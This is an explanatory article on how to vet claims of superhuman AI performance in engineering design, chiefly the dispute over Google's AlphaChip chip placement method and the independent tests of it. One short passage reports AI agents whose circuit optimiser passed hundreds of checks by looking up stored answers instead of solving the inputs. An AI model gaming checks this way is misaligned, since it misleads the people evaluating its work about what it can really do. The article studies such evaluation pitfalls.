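# Disputed claims of superhuman AI performance in engineering design, and how to vet them

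## What a claim of superhuman engineering design says

Since 2020, companies and university groups have reported AI systems that design computer chips, programs or algorithms better than human experts do. The best-known report concerns AlphaChip, Google's method for arranging the large blocks of a chip. Outsiders have contested several of these reports, mostly over whether the developers compared their system with a strong rival and gave both the same time and computing power. The answers also matter for AI safety because developers' safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has to apply stronger safeguards.

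*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or all of humanity working together. Here it means better than skilled human experts at a stated task, on a stated measure, under stated limits of time and resources.

### The parts of a claim

That definition leaves five things unspecified, and a claim is only as clear as its description of them: the task, the measure of quality, the time and computation allowed, the range of cases, and the baseline, which is the existing method or human performance that the developers compare the new system with.

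Video games show how much a claim of superhuman performance depends on the human baseline. Researchers used to score game-playing programs on a scale where 0% was a player acting at random and 100% was a fixed human score. On that scale, a program called Rainbow reached a median of about 200% across the old Atari games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) set 100% at the human world record instead. The same published scores then had a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games out of 58. Time limits also affect the comparison. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the program never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5, while people set their records over several hours of play.

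Compute accounting means stating all the computation behind a result, not just the running time, for every method compared. This includes earlier training and failed runs. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) multiplies processors by hours and counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Ten hours on eight graphics processors and 256 ordinary ones is then 3,360 processor-hours. This figure covers only the run itself, so any earlier training must be reported separately.

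The range of cases a claim covers is easy to forget. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), Zhu, Deng and colleagues at Fudan University asked AI agents to develop a general optimiser for one type of circuit. An early version passed hundreds of checks, but it was looking up each input in an archive and returning a stored good answer. Inputs missing from the archive exposed this, which more checks of the same sort would never have done because the circuits it returned were correct.

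### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company needs to arrange forty memory blocks on a chip so that the wiring is as short as possible. Two engineers, a new AI program and an older search program all attempt it, and the company records each layout's total wire length in metres.

| | After 6 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| New AI program | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Junior engineer | 11.0 | 10.2 |
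| Senior engineer | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Older search program | 9.9 | 9.7 |

At six hours the AI program's wiring is 9% shorter than the junior engineer's and 4% shorter than the senior engineer's. On this chip, with this limit, the program is superhuman. Give everyone two days and the senior engineer wins by 4%, so the same program is now inferior to a skilled human. Meanwhile the older search program is slightly ahead of the new one at both times. It was already superhuman at six hours, and a company that owns it has little reason to switch. (If results vary by 1% from run to run, the two programs are simply tied.)

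Suppose the AI program first trained for 60 hours on older chips. If the company uses it for only one chip, the six-hour layout took 66 hours. If the company uses it for thirty chips, training adds two hours to each, which brings the layout to eight hours. The company can honestly report either figure if it states which one it is using. The senior engineer also trained on older chips, for years, and nobody counts that time either.

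### Four claims that are easy to run together

"It works", "it is useful", "it beats earlier methods" and "it beats the best humans" are different claims, but people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

A design system works if it produces valid designs. It is useful if somebody gains by using it, even if its designs are no better than before but arrive sooner or free an engineer for other work. To show that it beats earlier methods, the developers need to compare it with the best of those methods, carefully tuned. To show that it beats the best humans, they need to compare it with good engineers who have their normal tools and enough time. A system can beat people without beating earlier software, as the invented example shows, and it can beat all earlier software in a field where people are still ahead.

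The other trials by Zhu and colleagues show that a result can support one claim without supporting a stronger one. In one trial, agents sped up a tool that swaps parts of a circuit for better equivalents. The new version made the same choice as the old one in all 250 decisions the team evaluated, with less computation, so it worked and was useful. But its advantage shrank when the team compared it with stronger baselines. In another trial, the agents worked on placement, the step that positions a chip's components. They produced theorems and working parts, but the complete program missed its target of a 5% improvement on both sets of test circuits.

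A high benchmark score needs similar care. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that operates commercial chip-design software. The team passed 84.4% of the paper's benchmark, while the same language model on its own passed 18.9%. These results are good evidence that the agents can do the work and that the agent system improves on the model alone, but they don't show how the agents compare with an engineer.

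Use in production is harder to classify. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) cites the use of AlphaChip layouts in several generations of Google's chips. A company that has invested heavily in a chip has good reason to reject bad layouts, so adoption is strong evidence that a method works and fairly strong evidence that it is useful. Only a comparison can show whether another method would have done better on the same chip.

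### How engineers design a chip

Designers start from a specification and describe the circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. Synthesis software translates this description into a netlist, a list of components and the connections, or nets, between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny ready-made circuits from the manufacturer's design kit. *Low-level optimizations in high-level HDLs* (2026) lists the usual cells as logic gates such as NAND and NOR, slightly larger logic functions, and flip-flops, which serve as memory. The remaining components are macros, large pre-designed blocks such as memories.

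A netlist has no geometry yet. Physical design supplies it, in roughly this order:

1. Floorplanning fixes the outline of the chip and the positions of its large blocks. Macro placement, the task in the AlphaChip dispute, is the part that positions the macros.
2. Power planning lays out the grid that delivers electricity.
3. Placement puts the standard cells into rows in the space that remains.
4. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the timing signal to every part of the chip.
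5. Routing draws the wires, on several layers of metal.

According to *Trinity* (2026), floorplanning moves tens to a few hundred blocks, while placement handles 100,000 to 10 million cells and routing handles a similar number of nets. After final checks, the design goes to a factory to be manufactured, packaged and tested.

Macro placement matters so much because the steps depend on each other. A floorplan limits where the cells can go, and Li and colleagues explain that the placement then determines how much congestion and timing margin there is in the later steps. Engineers may not notice that one memory is badly placed until the wires around it no longer fit. They then go back, and *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that they often repeat placement and routing many times.

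Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area: how much electricity the chip uses, how fast it runs, and how much silicon it takes up. They check speed through slack, the margin between when a signal arrives and when it has to arrive. Negative slack means the signal is late. "Worst negative slack" is how late the latest signal is, and "total negative slack" adds up how late all the late signals are.

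### Why engineering is harder to score than chess or Go

A chess match fixes most of the terms of comparison in advance. Both players face the same position under the same rules and a stated time limit, and everyone agrees who won. An engineering comparison has to create these conditions, and there are several obstacles to doing so.

Design goals can conflict. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compares several placement programs on the same processor design, carrying each layout through to the end. Compared with the default method in OpenROAD, a free set of chip-design tools, AutoDMP cut wire length by 17% and power and area by between 2% and 3%. On timing, however, its worst negative slack was almost twice as bad and its total negative slack more than three times as bad. AutoDMP's layout may be better for a battery-powered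 sensor with a slow clock, but not for a fast processor. A developer who decides which measure counts after seeing such results can nearly always claim an improvement.

Final quality is also slow to measure. Checking that two circuits compute the same function can take seconds, but a full pass through physical design can take hours, and a search program may need to judge thousands of layouts. So programs optimise a proxy cost, a quickly computed score that stands in for final quality. A common ingredient is half-perimeter wire length, which is the height plus the width of the smallest rectangle around all the points a net has to connect, summed over all nets. When Wang and colleagues computed this after placing the standard cells, it tracked the final wire length closely. The version that counts only macros is available much earlier, but it tracked the final length poorly. One program cut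 the macro-only estimate by 35% relative to OpenROAD but ended up with wiring about 10% longer. Any claim about chip quality therefore needs post-route metrics, which are the wire length, power, timing and area measured after all the wiring has been laid out.

Secrecy also makes such claims harder to check. Most industrial netlists are proprietary, and researchers have mostly tested their methods on small open designs that differ markedly from production chips, according to *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026). Goldie and colleagues add that standard licences for commercial layout tools prohibit public comparisons, and that they know of no open test designs for the most advanced manufacturing processes. *LOADBench* (2026) describes the same problem in analog design, where manufacturers' design kits are covered by non-disclosure agreements. Researchers can use free tools instead,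 but *ForgeEDA* (2025) found a significant performance gap between those and commercial ones, so beating a free tool may be little evidence of how a method compares with the state of the art. The situation has improved somewhat. Cheng and colleagues say that policy changes by tool vendors since late 2022 allowed them to publish the scripts that run the vendors' commercial software.

Secrecy hinders replication, in which an independent team tries to reproduce a published result. Without the original designs, the team has to substitute its own, and without the full code, it has to rebuild parts of the method. A failed attempt doesn't support the published claim, but the method might still work with other settings or on other chips. Both sides can therefore have reasonable arguments, and the dispute can last for years.

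The human side of the comparison is often the weakest, because hardly anyone records what the people did. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that handle images and text. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people. Language tests have had the same problem. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that one human score came from 3% of the questions that the machines had to answer, and another from online workers earning $3.60 an hour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, how the developers recruited them, and where their test differed from the machine's. Chip design papers don't usually report these details. Cheng and colleagues give the running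 time of every program to the hundredth of an hour, but all they say about their human experts is that they finished each design in under 12 hours.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The network takes a series of actions, and a formula turns the outcome into a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. In macro placement, each action puts one macro at a spot on a grid. Once all the macros are down, Google's code places the standard cells in clusters and computes the reward, which is the proxy cost with its sign reversed. Training therefore pushes the network towards a low proxy cost, which leads to a good chip only to the extent that proxy cost reflects chip quality. Developers can pre-train the network on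 earlier chips and then fine-tune it by training it further on the chip at hand. Simulated annealing, a classical rival, makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds, and it normally starts from scratch on every chip. A trained network can carry over some of what it learned from one chip to the next, which is the main attraction of the approach but also makes it hard to agree on how much computing the method uses.

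## Google's chip floorplanning method and the evidence Google offered

AlphaChip is Google's attempt to build a placement program that improves with experience. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) called AlphaChip's layouts for Google's AI chips "superhuman or comparable" and said each took under six hours. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), described the layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

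### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip works on one block of a chip at a time. A block is a module such as a memory controller, and a chip has dozens of them. In Google's AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a single block can contain a hundred or more macros and millions of standard cells.

Nobody can position millions of cells afresh for every trial layout, so a program called hMETIS first groups them into a few thousand clusters, keeping closely connected cells together. A further step uses a rough placement from the synthesis software to even out the cluster sizes. Whether that placement helps AlphaChip is disputed. AlphaChip also divides the block's area into a grid of at most 128 by 128 squares, which averaged about 30 by 30 in the *Nature* experiments. The centre of each macro must be at the centre of a square. Even with these simplifications, Mirhoseini and colleagues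 put the number of possible layouts at more than 10^2,500 for 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go.

The circuit then goes through a graph neural network, which works on points joined by lines. Each macro or cluster starts as a list of numbers for its type, size and position. The network computes a new list for each connection from the lists at its two ends, then a new list for each macro or cluster from the average of its connections' lists. After a few rounds, a macro's numbers also reflect its neighbours and their neighbours. Google first trained this network on a simpler task, predicting the wire length and congestion of 10,000 layouts of five TPU blocks, and then used it as the first part of the placement network.

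That network takes the macros one at a time, largest first, and gives every square a probability for each macro. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by the probabilities. After all the macros are placed, a force-directed method places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and adds a repulsive force between components that overlap.

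The program can now compute the proxy cost. In Circuit Training, the code that Google released in 2022, the formula is:

**proxy cost = 1.0 × wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion**

Wire length is the rescaled half-perimeter estimate. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the wires would use in the most crowded tenth of the grid. The reward is the negative of the cost calculated from these three measures. The agent receives it only after placing the last macro, and all earlier moves earn zero.

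The *Nature* experiments used the same formula but weighted density and congestion at 0.01 each, so both terms count fifty times as much relative to wire length in the public code. Eight runs on Ariane, an open-source processor design with 133 macros, averaged 0.120 for wire length, 0.573 for density and 0.972 for congestion. For these averages, wire length makes up 13% of the total cost of 0.892 under the public weights, but 89% of the total cost of 0.135 under the *Nature* weights.

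No set of weights is best on every metric. When Mirhoseini and colleagues raised the congestion weight from 0.01 to 1 on one TPU block, the wires became 10% longer, while the worst negative slack improved from 163 to 118 picoseconds. Total negative slack was best at a weight in between.

Training takes tens of thousands of layouts. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far any one update can shift the network's probabilities. When training ends, the program aligns the macros with the power grid, and commercial software places the real standard cells around them.

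### The experiments in the *Nature* paper

For the main experiment, the team pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours and then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five other blocks. Fine-tuning used 16 graphics processors and 512 experience collectors, which are processes that produce trial layouts in parallel for the network to learn from.

The six hours therefore exclude the pre-training. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors, which is the usual conversion, fine-tuning took 1,920 processor-hours per block and pre-training took 19,200 in total. Pre-training triples the computation per block when spread over the five test blocks, and adds 20% when spread over fifty.

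The human layouts were the production designs of an earlier TPU, which Google's engineers had refined over several months. The other baseline was RePlAce, a leading academic placement program. In the results for the five blocks, lower is better in every column:

| Block | Method | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wire length (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
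|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlphaChip | 84 | 23.3 | 1.682 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 |
| | Human | 136 | 47.6 | 1.681 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 |
| | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 1.693 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 |
| 2 | AlphaChip | 59 | 170.0 | 0.695 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 |
| | Human | 75 | 98.1 | 0.830 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 |
| | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 0.786 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 |
| 3 | AlphaChip | 11 | 2.2 | 0.868 | 1.38 | 20.80 | 0.04 |
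| | Human | 18 | 0.2 | 0.870 | 1.42 | 20.74 | 0.22 |
| | RePlAce | 193 | 3.9 | 0.867 | 1.36 | 18.84 | 0.19 |
| 4 | AlphaChip | 52 | 0.7 | 0.943 | 2.21 | 28.50 | 0.03 |
| | Human | 58 | 17.9 | 0.948 | 2.17 | 29.16 | 0.00 |
| | RePlAce | 58 | 11.2 | 0.944 | 2.21 | 27.37 | 0.03 |
| 5 | AlphaChip | 68 | 141.0 | 1.472 | 3.28 | 36.59 | 0.01 |
| | Human | 107 | 97.2 | 1.481 | 3.23 | 37.99 | 0.00 |
| | RePlAce | 156 | 254.6 | 1.477 | 3.24 | 31.83 | 0.04 |

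AlphaChip beat the engineers on worst negative slack in all five blocks. It had smaller area in four blocks, and lower power and shorter wires in three. It did worse on total negative slack in three blocks and on horizontal congestion in four. Across all seven metrics, including vertical congestion, AlphaChip won 20 of the 35 comparisons, tied one and lost 14.

Many of the margins are tiny. The engineers' wiring was 0.3% shorter on blocks 1 and 3, which is probably a tie, since the estimated wire length on Ariane varied by 1.6% between runs. The congestion losses may not matter much either, because every AlphaChip layout stayed well below the 1% at which Google's team considered a layout unusable. But AlphaChip's total negative slack was 73% worse than the engineers' on block 2 and 45% worse on block 5, which makes "comparable" a generous description of those two results. AlphaChip's clearest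 win was also on block 2, where it used 16% less area and 12% less power.

This is evidence for the strongest of the four claims, that a system beats the best humans, but only on some measures. The comparison has other weaknesses. The engineers supplied their own figures and may have used a slightly different version of the evaluation software. They also had a chip to deliver, and Mirhoseini and colleagues describe designers as stopping once a layout meets its criteria, so the engineers may have been capable of better layouts. The figures also come from a stage before detailed routing.

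The gap between AlphaChip's six hours and the engineers' several months is hard to interpret. An engineer could wait up to 72 hours for the commercial software to evaluate one layout, while AlphaChip used a proxy that takes a fraction of a second. Part of the gap is therefore waiting time that a person with the same proxy could also have avoided.

RePlAce did worse than AlphaChip on most measures, and by Google's criteria its layouts for the first three blocks were unusable. But it produced shorter wires on blocks 3, 4 and 5 (13% shorter on block 5), and it ran in under an hour on one processor. Google's team gave it the clustered netlist and a density setting that helped it, left most other settings at their defaults, and did not use its option to optimise timing. Andrew Kahng, a co-author of RePlAce and later one of AlphaChip's critics, corresponded with the team about the settings before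 publication, according to Goldie and colleagues. So there is good evidence that AlphaChip, with far more computing power, could beat this earlier method. The comparison doesn't show how well RePlAce would have done if the team had run it many times and kept the best result.

The team ran simulated annealing with 80 combinations of settings and random starts, for 18 hours each, and kept the best result for each block. Annealing still averaged 14.4% more wire length and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip. This also supports the claim that AlphaChip beats earlier methods, though the team measured both quantities with the proxy and not on finished layouts. Annealing used 2,880 processor-hours per block, compared with 1,920 for fine-tuning AlphaChip. With pre-training included, AlphaChip needs less computation only if Google spreads the pre-training over more than 20 blocks.

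Other experiments in the paper tested whether pre-training helps. A pre-trained network reached a lower proxy cost after 12 hours of fine-tuning than an untrained one did in 24, and networks pre-trained on 20 blocks did better than those pre-trained on two or five. Goldie (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, later ran both kinds of network for about 60 hours on another TPU block. They produced layouts of similar quality, so pre-training saved time on that block but didn't improve the final result. Goldie reasonably argues that pre-training is still useful because a production team can't wait several days for a layout.

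### What Google added later

Before releasing the code in 2022, a second team at Google reproduced the results twice, first with the original program and then with its own rewrite. This is good evidence that the method works and that the results did not depend on one group's handling of the software. It is weaker evidence about the comparison with humans, because rerunning AlphaChip doesn't test whether the baselines were strong enough.

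In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum to the paper. Google DeepMind's announcement, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, describes the addendum as giving more detail about the method and its impact on the field. It also explains that AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier TPU generations before placing blocks for a new one. Google named the method AlphaChip at the same time and released a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The checkpoint is not evidence for any of the four claims, but it lets outsiders test them without repeating Google's pre-training. It may not suit their chips, and Google recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip letting researchers train AI on custom chip*.

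#### The blind study

The most direct evidence that AlphaChip beats commercial software is an internal study that Google ran in May 2020. AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placement tools each laid out 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its anonymous layouts by their final quality figures, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had produced which layout. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. AlphaChip also came first most often overall, followed by the human experts.

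If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur by chance in about one in 20 such studies. For 15 to 1, the chance is about one in 1,900. The study was also well designed, because the engineers ranked the layouts by their numbers alone. Pictures would have identified AlphaChip's layouts, since it tends to arrange macros in a ring around the standard cells.

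The study is therefore stronger evidence than the *Nature* comparison with RePlAce that Google's method beats earlier methods, and it is some evidence that the method beats humans. But the vendors' licences hinder a public comparison, and Google has published only a short summary, which omits the names of both tools, how long each method ran and how carefully the commercial software was tuned. The vendors have also had more than six years since then to improve their products.

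#### Layouts in Google's chips

Google has reported how many AlphaChip layouts it used in several chips. For three TPU generations, it has also reported how much shorter the wiring was, on average, than in layouts by its own engineers:

| Chip | Date of final design or adoption | AlphaChip layouts | Average reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | 4.5% |
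| Trillium (TPU) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |
| Axion (general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 | not reported |

Goldie adds that Ironwood, a TPU announced in April 2025, also contains AlphaChip layouts. These counts support the claims that the method works and is useful. Goldie says it has saved thousands of hours of human effort and hundreds of millions of dollars, including the value of finishing earlier, but doesn't break the sum down.

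The wire-length figures go further and support the claim that AlphaChip beats human experts, but only on one measure. They would be more convincing with the timing, power and area for the same blocks, since in the *Nature* results AlphaChip's layouts could have shorter wires than the engineers' and still have worse total negative slack. It would also help to know which blocks the averages cover. If Google averaged only over the layouts it adopted, the figures will overstate AlphaChip's typical advantage, because engineers would have tended to pick the blocks where it did well.

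Very few comparisons with human layouts use results from after routing. An outside company does the detailed routing for Google's TPUs, which is expensive. Goldie reports that for TPU v4, Google once sent the company both an AlphaChip layout and a human layout of the same block. AlphaChip's layout met all the requirements and had slightly better figures than the human one. For TPU v5, Google sent only AlphaChip's layouts, so the published reductions in wire length for that generation presumably come from an earlier stage. Goldie's figures for one of these v5 blocks show no late signals after routing, which means the layout worked but not that it was better than an engineer's.

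#### MediaTek's statement

The large Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has also adopted the approach. Google DeepMind reports that MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up development of its most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area. SR Tsai, a senior vice president at MediaTek, said the company was using the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices". MediaTek had less reason than Google to want AlphaChip to look good, so its decision is useful evidence that the method has value outside Google. But neither company has given figures or named a baseline, and MediaTek changed the method and combined it with others, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from AlphaChip.

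### What production use shows

Critics have suggested that Google might be putting inferior layouts into its chips to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, arguing that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and that Google cares far more about its efficiency than about a paper. They also say the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after those layouts scored better than the human ones.

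This reply is strong, and it fits the history of TPU v4. The unusual shape of AlphaChip's layouts worried the TPU engineers, so they sent only one for detailed routing, along with their own layout of the same block. They would probably have been less cautious if their aim had been to promote a research paper. The team then used more AlphaChip layouts in each of the next three generations, and according to Google DeepMind these made up a growing share of the floorplan. The engineers probably would not have asked for fifteen more layouts if the first ten had disappointed them.

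But the argument only rules out layouts that were clearly worse than the alternatives the team had available. A company with its own reliable tool has less reason to spend months tuning someone else's. If AlphaChip only matched a good engineer but finished weeks earlier, Google would still have good reason to use it, and the layout counts would be much the same.

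## Independent tests of the chip floorplanning method

Two groups have compared AlphaChip with other methods. One worked inside Google, had access to TPU blocks, and wrote a draft that Google declined to publish. The other, at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip on public designs in 2023 and again in 2025. Both groups found that a well-built simulated annealing program usually reaches a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in less time. The San Diego team also found that engineers and a commercial program usually produced better finished layouts of large designs than AlphaChip did. AlphaChip's developers reject the draft and the 2023 study, mainly because they think the testers never ran the method properly.

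### The "Stronger Baselines" draft

The Google group's draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, became available on 28 March 2022, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) describes it in detail. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov, a placement researcher, co-wrote the draft, which would make this a description of his own work.

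The group used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits from a 2004 test set. It mainly argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing, which could swap, shift and mirror macros. The group added two more kinds of change, "move" and "shuffle", and a quick way to produce a sensible first layout. It then gave annealing and reinforcement learning the same proxy cost and computing resources, and annealing found better layouts. On the TPU blocks, pre-training made little difference to the comparison.

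The draft also ran RePlAce on whole circuits, as its developers intended, whereas the *Nature* team had run it on clusters of cells. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's wiring was 60% longer than RePlAce's. Markov attributes this to AlphaChip's grid, which spreads many small macros across the chip and so lengthens the wires between them.

Goldie and colleagues say they still don't know how the group produced its numbers. They gave Google's review committee one-line scripts that produced much better reinforcement learning results, which beat the draft's annealing program. The committee concluded that the experiments did not support the draft's claims. Google has not released the TPU blocks, so outsiders can't check either side's results on them, but the San Diego team was able to check the results on the IBM circuits.

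### The first San Diego assessment

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the code that Google released in 2022. Two components, the force-directed placer and the proxy cost calculation, came only as compiled programs. The team worked out what each did, wrote open versions, and used them in its own annealing program, which followed the draft's recipe.

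The main test covered three open designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). The team built each one in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technologies, giving six cases. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six, and AlphaChip had better total negative slack in four. On BlackParrot and MemPool, engineers beat AlphaChip on the final chip metrics.

The results on the IBM circuits were more lopsided. On all 17, RePlAce had the lowest proxy cost (1.46 on average), followed by annealing (2.13) and AlphaChip (2.43). But commercial software can't read the surviving files for these circuits, so the team could compare only proxy costs and estimated wire lengths. The team also may not have run AlphaChip as well as it could have, because on 15 of the 17 circuits its AlphaChip runs gave longer wires than those in the "Stronger Baselines" draft.

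Google engineers ran their internal version on the team's 45-nanometre Ariane design and got a similar training curve and similar final metrics, which gave the team some assurance that its set-up was correct. Goldie and colleagues reply that these results confirmed only that the software ran on one simple case without pre-training. They add that the same engineers had warned the team before publication about its limited computing power and its cost weights.

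### Google's objections and the 2025 update

Goldie and colleagues made five main technical objections in 2024. Cheng and colleagues designed their peer-reviewed update to address them and list no remaining gaps, but gaps remain for at least two of the objections.

The most important objection was that the San Diego team never pre-trained the network for the 2023 study. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, by a version that had never seen a game. The team had followed published instructions in which Google described training from scratch and reported results at least as good as those in *Nature*. For the update, the team fine-tuned the checkpoint that Google released in 2024.

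The results partly support Google. On Ariane, the pre-trained checkpoint took about as long as an untrained network to reach a good layout, though Google researchers had once reported a fivefold difference on another design. Pre-training clearly helped on the larger designs. In five of the six large cases, both versions trained successfully, and the checkpoint's proxy cost was 8% to 15% lower and its wiring 6% to 31% shorter. In the sixth, only the checkpoint trained successfully. These are single runs, and wire length on BlackParrot had varied by about 8% between runs in 2023, so the largest gains may be partly luck. Even so, the 2023 study probably understated AlphaChip's performance on large designs.

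The update could not follow Google's recommendation to pre-train AlphaChip on a varied collection of the user's own blocks. Instead, the team made seven variants of a single design by flipping it and shifting its outer connections. Networks pre-trained on such variants of Ariane did worse than Google's checkpoint. On the 45-nanometre MemPool, pre-training converged with three or four variants but not with five or seven. A company that can pre-train on years of its own chip designs might get much better results.

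Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 study used less computing power than the *Nature* paper, with 26 experience collectors and 8 graphics processors instead of 512 and 16. The update used 256 collectors but kept 8 graphics processors. A 2022 paper by Google researchers recommended a set-up with eight graphics processors and found that extra collectors speed up training without improving the result. A direct comparison on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the one design that Google has released, is more convincing. The San Diego runs reached a proxy cost of 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it, both better than the 0.787 of the best run in Google's repository. The hardware was therefore good enough for Ariane, but it is less certain that it was good enough for designs many times larger.

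The third objection concerned convergence, the point at which further training stops helping. Goldie and colleagues examined the training curves for four of the 2023 cases. Two were still improving when training stopped, and two had gone wrong partway. The update doubled the training from 200 to 400 iterations and restarted failed runs. Some still failed, and on one design, one run succeeded and another failed on the same machine with the same settings and random seed. An outside team can't easily rule out that an engineer who knows the program well could prevent such failures.

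The objection about old chip technologies is stronger than it may seem, because below about 10 nanometres manufacturers have to print some layers in several passes, and congestion becomes a problem at lower densities. A cost formula tuned for such chips may need different weights on older ones. Markov replies that half-perimeter wire length scales with the chip, so a method that does 20% worse on this measure has a problem in any technology. His reply is right for wire length but doesn't cover congestion or timing. The update added versions of all three designs in an academic 7-nanometre technology, and Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane, and the overall pattern stayed the same. But Google's file lacks the timing and layout data needed for a full pass through physical design, so there are still no post-route results on a production process as advanced as Google's.

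The weakest of the five objections is the last, that the San Diego team did a "massive reimplementation" and might have introduced errors. The team ran AlphaChip with Google's code in both studies. It used its own versions of the two hidden components inside the annealing program, then scored every method's final layout with Google's compiled program.

Two smaller disputes are closer to being settled, one in Google's favour. The 2023 study found that AlphaChip's wires were 7% to 10% longer when its input lacked a sensible placement from commercial software. Goldie and colleagues saw no such effect on a TPU block, and neither did the update on the 7-nanometre Ariane. In the other dispute, Goldie and colleagues called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer. But the program was already available in 2019, and the update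 found broadly similar results on Ariane with releases 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1.

### The stronger annealing program

An annealing program accepts every random change that lowers the proxy cost. Under the standard rule, it accepts a change that raises the cost by an amount Δ with probability

**e^(−Δ/T)**

where T, the "temperature", falls as the run proceeds. In the San Diego program, T starts at 0.005. A change that raises the cost by 0.005 therefore has a 37% chance of acceptance at first. Once T has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Early in the run the program can escape from a mediocre layout by making it temporarily worse, and later it only refines what it has.

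The 2023 program ran 320 searches that never exchanged information, and kept the best result. The update runs 80 searches, half starting with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the chip and half with the macros packed from one corner. It also adds a 1994 method called "go with the winners". After each tenth of the run except the last, the program copies each of the eight best layouts into ten searches, which then make different random changes. This drops poor layouts early. On BlackParrot, each search tries about 40 million changes in all.

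The new program used a quarter of the processors and reached a proxy cost up to 26% better than the old one's, although it did worse on one of the three 45-nanometre designs. Other researchers, including a reviewer of the paper, have replicated the annealing results. The program uses AlphaChip's grid, clusters and cost formula, so the comparison mostly isolates the search method, and Google can't attribute a lower cost from annealing to a different objective.

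### Results on nine test cases

The update's main comparison covers Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool in three technologies. The table gives the length of the finished wiring, with AlphaChip's result set to 100 in each case, so a number below 100 means shorter wires. AlphaChip here means Google's pre-trained checkpoint after fine-tuning.

| Design | Technology (nm) | Annealing | RePlAce | Commercial tool | Engineers |
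|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 45 | 80 | 103 | 81 | 94 |
| Ariane | 12 | 89 | 102 | 84 | 104 |
| Ariane | 7 | 87 | 90 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot | 45 | 87 | 81 | 70 | 78 |
| BlackParrot | 12 | 87 | 75 | 66 | 71 |
| BlackParrot | 7 | 82 | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool | 45 | 102 | 101 | 91 | 96 |
| MemPool | 12 | 102 | 98 | 86 | 93 |
| MemPool | 7 | 99 | 96 | 85 | 90 |

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases, and shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost than annealing on all three versions of MemPool, the largest design, so the ranking depends on the circuit. By Cheng and colleagues' count, AlphaChip also had better total negative slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, so the results slightly favour AlphaChip on timing.

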